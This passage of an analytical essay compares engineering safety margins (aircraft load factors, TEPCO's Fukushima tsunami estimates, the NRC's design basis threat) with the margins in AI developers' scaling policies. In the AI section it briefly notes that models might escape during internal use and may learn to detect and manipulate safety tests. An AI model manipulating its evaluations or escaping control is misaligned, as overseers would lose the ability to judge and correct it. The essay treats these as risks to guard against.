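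Better analysis can make structures weaker. Muller and Schmid describe a case in which simplified calculations required up to 70% more steel than a rigorous analysis. Engineers who switch to the rigorous analysis but keep the same official safety factor will lose that extra strength, perhaps without noticing they had relied on it.

### Early warnings in AI company policies

Anthropic (2023) tried to build a margin into its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. It planned to test for warning signs before a model reached the next level. Anthropic said elsewhere that it ran these tests at regular intervals as the computing power used in training increased.

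Testing at intervals requires a buffer. Suppose a company tests after every doubling of compute, and its warning tests are triggered at a third of the compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that only just passes can reach two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next test. The gap between tests therefore uses up a factor of two of the threefold buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5 for every other error.

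More efficient algorithms also use up the buffer, because they make models more capable on the same hardware. Developers therefore measure "effective" compute, which includes these gains. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), hardware and efficiency each contribute a threefold gain in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a threefold buffer lasts six months. It would last three months if progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic treats as a possible sign that AI is automating its own development.

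The 2023 policy also built some margin into its tests. A model reached Level 3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic regarded this as an early sign of that ability. A model also reached Level 3 if further work, costing less than 1% of what its training cost, could bring it to that point. This rule allows for some improvement after the test, but someone had to choose the 1% figure.

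In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February. The standard in the version that took effect in July 2026 is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions relied on AI Safety Levels. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends the new standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone, because a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe.

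Some early triggers remain. As soon as it is plausible that models could commit sabotage, Anthropic wants their developers to argue that they will not. For the automation of research, it says only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

Other companies have similar policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But a margin has to be measured from a limit, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

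### What an AI margin would multiply

Aircraft engineers can measure the load they multiply by a safety factor. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to check their methods of calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. The stress in a wing usually rises roughly in proportion to the load. Compute is also easy to measure, but nobody knows how danger depends on it. A model's ability to do something dangerous could stay near zero through several doublings of compute and then appear within one. In that case, even with a threefold buffer, tests would find nothing until the model was already dangerous.

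Test scores are closer to what matters, but they can't be treated like loads either, because a model that completes half of a list of tasks is not two-thirds as dangerous as one that completes three-quarters of them. A company can still set its trigger at an easier level than the one it fears, as Anthropic did, but it cannot say how much safety this adds the way engineers can say a wing has 50 tonnes to spare.

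Engineers also test the margin itself on the ground, where a wing can break with nobody on board. Muller and Schmid describe how engineers load an airframe up to its ultimate load, and normally restrict early test flights to 80% of certain design loads until the ground test is finished. Zipay and colleagues insist that no safety factor, however large, can replace such tests.

A company can't test an AI model that is past the danger threshold without first building one. Anthropic noted in 2023 that merely possessing some models would be risky, since someone might steal them or they might escape during internal use. It described its policy as partly "building the airplane while flying it". In its 2026 policy, Anthropic added that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which aircraft wings cannot do.

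Early spacecraft design may be a better model for AI than airliners. At that stage engineers do not know the loads well, so they multiply their first estimates by an "uncertainty factor" of at least 1.5, in addition to applying the ordinary safety factor. They reduce the uncertainty factor as the design matures, and can drop it once they have built the structure and verified their models. Larsen and Raju call it "empirical, arbitrary", and Zipay and colleagues want engineers to stop using it routinely because it adds weight that is almost impossible to remove later. An AI developer could still start with a large buffer and reduce it only when evidence shows how abilities grow. But each new generation of AI models may make the old evidence less relevant.

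### The case for a crude number

A public number has advantages even if nobody can derive it. Regulators can check whether a wing held 1.5 times its limit load, and a manufacturer that wants to use 1.4 has to ask. In 1939 the head of structures at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the factor because of newer aluminium alloys. He was told that the factor also allowed for fatigue, errors in stress analysis and uneven material, and might help an aircraft hit by shell fire. The Air Corps left it at 1.5, though Zipay and colleagues would dispute some of those reasons.

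Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard such rules as methods for making decisions with incomplete data, not as criteria of what is right. This seems the best defence of a crude compute buffer. It could be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins, if it made companies stop and check for danger early enough. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. A requirement for strong arguments is harder to police, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

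People can also apply a simple number beyond its original purpose. Air Force engineers chose a factor of 1.4 for the booster of the X-20, a planned spaceplane, and intended it to be used with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA later accepted 1.4 throughout its spaceflight programmes without the 1.1, although it added other safeguards, such as adjusting the flight software to the conditions on launch day.

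A fixed number is also hard to argue down only if the people arguing cannot remove it. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Navy disagreed about the safety factor for missiles. Their joint committee settled the dispute by removing the number from its draft and letting each user insert its own, though the specification published in 1959 did include a factor, 1.25. An aircraft manufacturer cannot remove the 1.5 factor, because that rule has the force of law. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so the company was free to rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the change, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

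## The tsunami height assumed at Fukushima Daiichi

An aircraft's safety factor protects it only if engineers have estimated the load reasonably well. At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast, the load was a tsunami. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), badly underestimated how high it would be.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's external power. The reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, so emergency diesel generators started to run the cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 generators, along with batteries, switchgear and seawater pumps. Three reactor cores melted over the following days, and about 150,000 people had to evacuate.

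A system's design basis is the set of conditions it is required, or claimed, to withstand. TEPCO expressed the design basis for tsunamis as a height above a local reference sea level. TEPCO made all of the estimates below itself. Most are taken from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), a US review.

| Year | Estimated height | Earthquake assumed | What TEPCO did |
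|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chile, 1960 | Put the main reactor buildings on ground at 10 m |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Based on past earthquakes off north-east Japan | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m at the coast, up to 15.7 m on the site | Magnitude 8.2, which government experts thought possible | Asked for further study |
| 2008 | 8.7–9.2 m | A repeat of the earthquake of the year 869 | Searched for traces of the old tsunami |
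| 2009 | 6.1 m | Same method as in 2002, with newer seabed and tide data | Raised seawater pumps again |

The 5.7 m and 15.7 m figures are different measurements, though people often compare them. The first is the height of the sea at the coast, and the second is the level the water reaches after running up the land. The estimated height at the coast rose from 5.7 m to 10.2 m, and the 2011 tsunami measured about 13 m there. The 15.7 m calculated in 2008 was close to the actual flood level, which TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* gives as 14 to 15 m around most of the main buildings.

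### From 3.1 to 5.7 metres

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) explains that the company based the assumed height on the 1960 tsunami because it was the highest on record and no other definitive standard existed. The government granted the licence on that basis. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) points out that the application gave the height as 3.122 m, which is more precise than tsunami engineers could achieve even today. TEPCO also cut the bluff at the site down from about 30 m to 10 m, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and put the buildings closer to bedrock.

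The second figure came from a method in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Engineers start from past earthquakes, vary the fault's details in a computer model, and design for the highest wave that results. That wave is typically about twice as high as the highest recorded tsunami, which TEPCO considered conservative enough.

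The method divides the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and gives each a maximum earthquake based on its history. TEPCO used a magnitude of about 7.5 for Fukushima. The 2011 earthquake released nearly 180 times as much energy. TEPCO knew of no large earthquake along the nearby stretch of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another, so it assumed no tsunami source there.

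Research on past tsunamis along this coast covered only about 400 years. By the rule of three, 400 years without a great earthquake rules out, with 95% confidence, only earthquakes that happen more often than about once in 130 years. Yet nuclear designers were generally willing to ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. TEPCO later admitted that its safety departments had never raised this mismatch with the tsunami specialists.

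The parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), criticises how the engineers' society arrived at the method, describing an "unclear process" with "improper involvement" by the electric power companies. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that the senior author of a 2007 journal article summarising the method worked for TEPCO at the time. TEPCO acknowledges that some of the society's members had raised the possibility of a larger tsunami, but the method left out their views because they were in the minority.

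The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), accepted the method as a standard without examining its validity, although TEPCO's own industry had helped to write it. NISA also did not review the new figure of 5.7 m that TEPCO obtained with the method, or update the plant's licence. A senior NISA official later confirmed that the agency had not commissioned or reviewed any modelling of how far a tsunami would run up at Fukushima Daiichi.

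### The calculation that gave 15.7 metres

In July 2002, five months after the engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted one of the method's assumptions by forecasting that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO realised that this would raise its tsunami estimate, and left the matter to a probabilistic study by the engineers' society. Because data were scarce, the study relied partly on a vote among experts, and its results varied considerably depending on which experts were chosen.

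TEPCO had other warnings. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant near Madras. After a NISA study group on flooding in 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves of increasing height would do to one reactor and what might protect it. TEPCO later judged some of the trainee's ideas useful even with hindsight, but at the time nobody seriously considered them.

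TEPCO finally modelled the government forecast in 2008, during a safety review that NISA had ordered for all plants. It simulated the fault that caused a destructive tsunami further north in 1896 as if it lay off Fukushima, and got a tsunami height of 15.7 m. A wall to keep it out would have cost several tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars. TEPCO's managers decided they could not verify the result, and in June 2009 they asked the engineers' society to review it. They expected a new method in 2013. NISA did not receive the 15.7 m figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

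The price of a wall was one deterrent. TEPCO says its staff also feared that admitting a need for better tsunami protection would imply that the plant was unsafe, and that regulators and local communities would then demand excessive measures. Its designers also would not start on protective measures until the civil engineers had settled what tsunami height to assume. This changed only in August 2010, when the person coordinating the issue at TEPCO worried that waiting for the review would cause further delay. The company then formed a working group to study ways of reducing a tsunami's impact, but it had not led to any new protection by the time of the earthquake.

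### Whether better practice would have prevented the accident

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue that TEPCO and NISA fell behind international practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advised plants to prepare for earthquakes and tsunamis that might occur once in 10,000 years. Researchers had found sediment suggesting that huge tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years, and one catalogue listed twelve tsunamis of more than 10 m in and around Japan since 1498.

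Acton and Hibbs also describe precautions that others took. After a storm flooded the Blayais plant in 1999, France reassessed flood protection at all 19 of its nuclear plants. The work took seven years and cost 110 million euros, or about 6 million per plant. At Tokai, south of Fukushima, a smaller company had begun to wall off and waterproof two pits containing seawater pumps. In 2011 water entered the unfinished pit, and the plant lost one of its three diesel generators. The finished pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps that cooled the other two.

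Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who specialise in tsunamis, find faults in the modelling itself. They focus on an analysis that TEPCO presented in November 2010, which again arrived at 5.7 m and declared the plant safe:

- TEPCO assumed a magnitude of about 7.5, although a well-known Japanese paper from 1975 had argued that the largest earthquakes on such a plate boundary can vary in size and place.
- The model used a grid of 20 m squares, too coarse to represent the plant's small harbour. Researchers studying a Greek harbour of similar size in 2010 used 2 m.
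- TEPCO apparently treated the tsunami like water rising in a bathtub. In reality, a wave that hits a vertical wall can run up to more than twice its original height.
- Between 1992 and 2010, tsunamis from earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 had reached maximum heights of 3 to 30 m on land. A quick comparison should have made the modellers suspicious of their result.

They also ask why TEPCO added no safety factor, when nuclear standards specify a factor of 1.5 for ground motion. The complaint is fair, but a factor of 1.5 would have raised the assumed height from 5.7 m to only about 8.6 m, which is still below the ground on which the reactor buildings stood. TEPCO would have needed a factor of about 2.3 to reach the height of the 2011 tsunami at the coast. A safety factor can correct for modest errors in an estimated load, but not for leaving out the kind of earthquake that causes the largest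 load.

TEPCO's defenders can reply that the 15.7 m figure was provisional and came from a disputed forecast. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that there was no record of magnitude 8 earthquakes off Fukushima, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. Other official estimates were also too low. A 2005 government hazard map put the maximum magnitude off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi at 7.7 to 8.0. Even the earthquake in the disputed forecast had only about a sixteenth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake.

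Acton and Hibbs treat the 2008 calculation as a model of the 869 earthquake, and say TEPCO should have followed it up immediately because that earthquake had really happened. This slightly weakens their case, because the run that gave 15.7 m used the hypothetical earthquake from the government forecast. TEPCO's separate run for the 869 earthquake gave at most 9.2 m at the coast, below the level of the main site. That result was still worrying, because it was well above the design basis and water can run up to ground higher than the wave's height at the coast. In 2011 a 9 m wave flooded TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, which stands at 12 m.

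Acton and Hibbs accept that warning signs are easier to spot after a disaster, and say only that the tsunami "might" have been predicted with better practice. The National Research Council, which was not asked to judge TEPCO's preparations, found the company's lack of urgency after 2008 "puzzling". TEPCO had acted quickly on other dangers. After a 2007 earthquake, it built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi, which helped its workers in 2011.

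Japanese courts have also disagreed. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered protection based on the 2008 calculation, a seawall built for that tsunami would probably not have stopped the much larger one that came. A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court considered the government forecast reliable enough to require action, and found that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the disaster.

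In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal negligence charges, and in June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. Both courts concluded that the evidence available at the time did not make such a tsunami foreseeable enough to hold the executives responsible.

The courts were partly deciding different questions. A criminal court may reasonably refuse to convict someone for ignoring a contested forecast, but a plant can need protection long before the evidence would support a conviction. In 2008 TEPCO had good reason to doubt that 5.7 m was the limit, though it lacked good evidence that a 15.7 m flood was likely. Some precautions were cheap enough to justify on that doubt alone.

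Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate that generators 6 m above the base of the plant would probably have survived, and that moving them would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a huge tsunami comes once in a thousand years, one in ten of these causes a meltdown, and a meltdown costs $100 billion, the expected loss over ten years is about $100 million, hundreds of times the cost of moving the generators. The National Research Council warns that such measures might not have been enough in 2011, though they could have reduced the damage and given the operators more time. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare this warning to a driver's claim that keeping a proper distance might not have helped because his brakes could have failed.

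### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, at about 80 km compared with 150 km, and the tsunami that hit it was about as high. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 m, and all three reactors shut down safely.

An in-house committee chose that height in 1968. Its engineers interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that about 3 m was a likely maximum, almost the same as TEPCO's first figure. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although they did not know how high either had reached locally, and decided to build far above their estimate. Press accounts after 2011 credited Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, with insisting on 14.8 m when colleagues thought a lower site would be high enough.

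In 2002 Tohoku Electric applied the same engineers' method as TEPCO and got 13.6 m, more than twice TEPCO's figure. The results differed largely because the companies used different past earthquakes. Tohoku Electric modelled earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6, while TEPCO used one of about 7.5 for a plant on the same coast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that plants so close together had such different design earthquakes. In 2002 the IAEA recommended considering hazards within 150 km of a plant, and it doubled that distance in 2010.

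Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the tsunami. Water still got into a reactor building's basement through a conduit from the seawater pumps, and only one of the plant's five external power lines kept working. If the wave had been two metres higher, people might now cite Onagawa as another example of a company relying on too low a tsunami estimate.

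### Planning for the number to be wrong

A flooded power plant can fail suddenly rather than gradually, which engineers call a cliff edge. At Fukushima Daiichi, the reactors had power until the water reached the generators and switchgear, so a few extra metres of water cut off nearly all of it. TEPCO concedes that its managers focused on whether an enormous tsunami would come and gave too little thought to what would happen if one did.

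Beyond-design-basis conditions are more severe than those a system was built and argued to withstand. Before 2011, Japan left preparations for them largely to nuclear plant operators. The parliamentary inquiry found that these preparations covered problems inside the plant, such as human error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. It also found that some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment it was meant to replace. When regulators moved towards binding rules in 2010, the operators lobbied to slow them down.

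Japanese executives and officials told Acton and Hibbs that NISA first responded to the accident by telling coastal plants to build seawalls at least 15 m high, roughly the level of the flood that had just occurred. TEPCO had used the same reasoning in 1966, when it adopted the height of the most recent large tsunami.

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued rules that took effect in July 2013 and apply to existing plants as well as new ones. The rules raised the design basis by requiring each plant to withstand a newly assessed tsunami. Operators must also assume that the ordinary safety systems have failed anyway, and must have other ways to supply power, cool the fuel and limit the release of radioactive material.

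TEPCO now says that backup equipment should be of different kinds and in different places. Fukushima Daiichi had plenty of generators, but a single flood could reach nearly all of them. The one that survived was air-cooled, so it did not need the ruined seawater pumps. Workers used it to supply two reactors, and neither melted down. Portable generators and pumps on high ground provide similar protection, whether a plant is hit by a tsunami, a fire or an attack. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to an explosion or fire. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the same measures might have prevented the Fukushima accident if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

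Such requirements still contain assumptions about how bad an emergency can get. In 2011 a US task force recommended that plants prepare for up to 72 hours without mains or emergency generator power. Synolakis and Kânoğlu question whether that allows enough margin, since Fukushima Daiichi had no external power for almost nine days.

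## The attackers a US nuclear plant must be able to repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, sets a design basis for human attackers as well as for natural hazards. This "design basis threat" is a hypothetical attacking force of a set size, with specified training, weapons and tactics. Plant owners must employ private guards and build barriers that could stop this force from causing a release of radioactive material.

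NRC wrote its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. It revised the threat again in April 2003 in response to the September 2001 attacks. Most of what the public knows about the 2003 revision comes from *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

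The design basis threat is the attack NRC thinks plants must withstand "to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety", rather than the worst attack that could happen. Since 1967, NRC's regulations have also excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or anyone else. Officials told GAO that the original worry was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003 NRC did not use this exemption to exclude al Qaeda, but it said that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop some threats, such as an attack from the air, and left those to the government.

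The guards must keep the attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a radioactive release. They do not strictly have to defeat the attackers, because that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private forces to use.

### How NRC revised the threat in 2003

The NRC's threat analysts began with intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world, very little of which concerned nuclear plants. For each weapon or tactic, they asked who had used it and how often, how easy it was to obtain, and whether the target had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They gave less weight to methods seen only in civil wars, since terrorists preparing an attack in the United States would find it harder to organise and stay hidden.

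The analysts chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger force but thought authorities would be more likely to discover it in advance. They also reasoned that several cells, like those of September 2001, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Intelligence officials had no information that contradicted this, but they told GAO the size of a future attack was uncertain.

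In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut to the size NEI proposed | Agreed |
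| Weapons | One would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete, and another would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against | Dropped several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

Strong intelligence supported including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the decision gave no reason for leaving them out.

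In the commissioners' written votes, one considered the two weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them, but wanted staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third voted to include both, and told GAO that he thought the defence against one of them was affordable.

NEI, whose members would pay for any added security, put the industry's security spending since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site. At the top of NEI's range, defending all 65 sites against the weapon in the table would have cost another $455 million at the start and up to $130 million a year afterwards.

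### Whether "reasonable" needs a definition

GAO did not show that industry pressure caused the changes. NRC officials said staff had changed their recommendations after further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. GAO objected that the process gave the appearance of industry influence, because the same analysts judged the threat and heard from companies about the cost of defending against it. NRC said it had combined the two tasks deliberately, to respond faster after September 2001. In its formal reply to the audit, NRC (2006) said it had since given other staff the job of collecting outside comments.

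GAO's other main recommendation was that NRC write down the factors that decide what a private force can reasonably be expected to face, and how much weight each factor gets. NRC rejected it, replying that "detailed prescriptive criteria" could unduly restrict the commissioners' legal authority. Officials had also told GAO that the commissioners' written votes explained the decisions well enough. GAO answered in *Nuclear Power* (2006), its testimony to a congressional committee, that these votes showed commissioners applying different criteria.

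NRC could explain its reasons without adopting a formula, which it rightly says could produce bad decisions when the threat changes. The design basis threat combines a prediction about what attackers might bring with a judgement about how much of it a private company should have to stop. When a weapon disappears from the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction or the judgement changed. They need to know because the police or the army must be ready for a weapon that terrorists may well have but guards cannot reasonably stop, while nobody needs to do anything about one that terrorists are unlikely to have.

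The Department of Energy owns sites that terrorists might also try to sabotage. It used intelligence similar to NRC's to choose the number of attackers, but its design basis threat included several weapons that NRC's did not. GAO reported that adding those weapons to the threat for nuclear power plants would have required substantial further security measures.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests the guards with force-on-force inspections. A professional team, using lasers instead of live weapons, tries to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would cause a radioactive release. In 2005, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days.

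Edwin Lyman works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, and has long criticised NRC's approach to security. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes an earlier version of the programme. By 1998 NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the mock attackers succeeded at 27 of those 57, although the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. NRC cancelled the programme that summer under industry pressure, then reinstated it after staff leaked their objections to the press. In 2005 Congress made NRC-run inspections every three years a legal requirement.

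By November 2005, NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites against the revised threat, and most had performed well. GAO's staff observed three inspections at two sites. At one site, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in every mock attack. In two of the attacks they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" the attackers first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

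In two of the mock attacks, the guards at that site mistakenly left their outer posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat contained. Nobody then covered the hole in the perimeter, where one more attacker could have entered. The guards were preparing for the number in the design basis threat, which GAO describes as less than the largest possible attack.

GAO also saw a lapse in protecting information about a planned scenario, which may have helped the guards perform better. The tests were also easier to anticipate because sites received 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, the mock attacks followed the same timetable each time, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began.

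Even a perfectly secret test is a small sample. If a site repels three independent mock attacks, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of failing any one such attack is no higher than 63%. The mock attackers also have to stay within the design basis threat, so a pass is little evidence that the site could repel a stronger force. The NRC approved tougher mock attacks in the 2000s, but only for sites that had clearly succeeded in the first two and volunteered for a harder one.

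Lyman reports that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. In February 2026, King asked the commissioners to approve changes to the inspections (*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, 2026). NRC's staff recommended two exercises per inspection and an option for operators to help more with writing the scenarios, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In April the commissioners went further and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which the operator will run one exercise while NRC's staff observe. Repelling a single mock attack rules out only a chance of failure above 95%.

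The NRC's wider changes to security inspections will cut the resources used by about half. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the NRC defends the changes by arguing that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. That may well improve routine inspections, but it is a weaker argument for letting operators run the mock attacks. An operator that helps design the test has an interest in passing it, and can leak the scenario to its guards more easily than an outside team could.

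### Who gets to see the threat

The NRC publishes only a general description of the attackers, which in 2006 included several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The exact number of attackers and the list of weapons are secret, because terrorists who knew how large a force the guards had prepared for could bring a larger one.

The secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the threat is realistic. GAO noted that this made it hard for NRC to reassure people who thought security was too weak. The companies that pay for the defences can read the draft and object to it, but most people who live near a plant cannot.

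NRC's recent consultations followed a similar pattern. In October 2025, NEI sent NRC a non-public letter recommending changes to the design basis threat. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) records a three-hour discussion of the letter between 13 NRC staff and 16 people from NEI, power companies and other firms. A policy branch arranged the meeting, consistent with NRC's 2006 promise to keep its threat analysts away from initial industry feedback. NRC also invited federal and state officials with security clearance to a closed meeting in June, but it listed only industry representatives as outside participants for a July session (NRC, 2026).

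More scrutiny is possible without helping attackers. GAO wrote a classified version of its audit, and in 2005 Congress directed NRC to revise its description of the threat through a process that let the public comment on a less detailed version. NRC could also publish the criteria that GAO asked for. Terrorists who read a rule about how much a company should pay to reduce a given risk would learn very little about which weapons its guards can stop.

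### Drones

Operators must report drone activity around their plants, but a report does not establish who was flying the drone or why. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Bowers, the head of NRC's reactor security branch, says that NRC knows of no specific, credible drone threat to US nuclear plants.

The NRC does not require plants to defend against drones. NucNet's *US Regulator Sees No Need for Defence of Nuclear Plants* (2019) reported that the agency decided this in 2019 after a two-year review. The NRC also points out that guards have no legal authority to shoot drones down.

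The decision followed a classified study with Sandia National Laboratory, a government research centre. NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020) summarises the findings. The study found no serious weakness that attackers could exploit with commercially available drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal nuclear material. It also concluded that spying from the air would add nothing to the design basis threat, which already assumes that attackers have inside information.

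The second finding is convincing within its scope, because attackers can learn more from an employee than from a camera. The first depends on which drones people can buy, and that has changed since 2019. UCS's *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* argued that improving technology had already given terrorists new ways to defeat a plant's security. Lyman now also points to drones with advanced military capabilities. Neither side can settle the matter in public, because the full study is secret.

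### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC published its proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), in June 2026. The physical-security proposals keep the existing design basis threat as the standard that reactors have to meet, but would change how they can meet it:

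- Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely partly on local police, or entirely on them if the commissioners approved.
- Guards would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year.
- The main objective would be to keep radiation doses below set limits, instead of specifically preventing severe damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

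The proposal was still not final in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) identified a different rule, on using government test data in licence applications, as the first major reactor change NRC had finalised under the order.

NRC argues that its old margins were excessive. The commissioners decided in 2016 that security rules should not aim for "zero risk" and that the "high assurance" those rules required meant the same as the "reasonable assurance" in safety rules. In NRC's announcement of the 2026 proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the regulations had reflected past threats and technologies instead of present ones. NRC also says that modern sensors can outperform guards watching a lit fence, and that some new reactors may be safe enough by design to need less protection.

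NRC used a similar argument about aircraft. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) explains that NRC has added an expiry provision to a rule that makes applicants assess what an aircraft crash would do to a reactor. NRC said the rule's costs and design constraints outweighed its safety benefit. Some commenters replied that NRC had undervalued the benefit and that other regulations did not fully cover the danger.

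Critics of the security proposal focus on its new objective. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says this objective would excuse guards from preventing attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC says existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent severe core damage, but this does not mean the proposal would require them to. Lyman also doubts that local police, who have other duties and less specialised training, could replace a plant's own guards.

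The expected savings give a rough idea of how small a risk would matter. NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also relaxes drug testing, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. If a meltdown would cost $100 billion, the changes are worthwhile only if they raise the yearly chance of one anywhere in the country by less than about 1 in 2,000. Experience can't confirm that the increase is that small, because even 25 years without an armed attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of an attack is below about 11%, and the guards may have deterred attacks during that time.

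NRC is separately reviewing the design basis threat itself. NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026) records a unanimous vote to close a 26 August meeting on "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat" to the public, because it would probably involve classified information. Any such change would matter more under the June proposal, which would let a reactor avoid most physical security requirements if its owner showed that the assumed attackers could not cause a release above the dose limits, even if no guards or operators intervened. If NRC assumed weaker attackers, more reactors could qualify.

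## The height of Dutch flood defences

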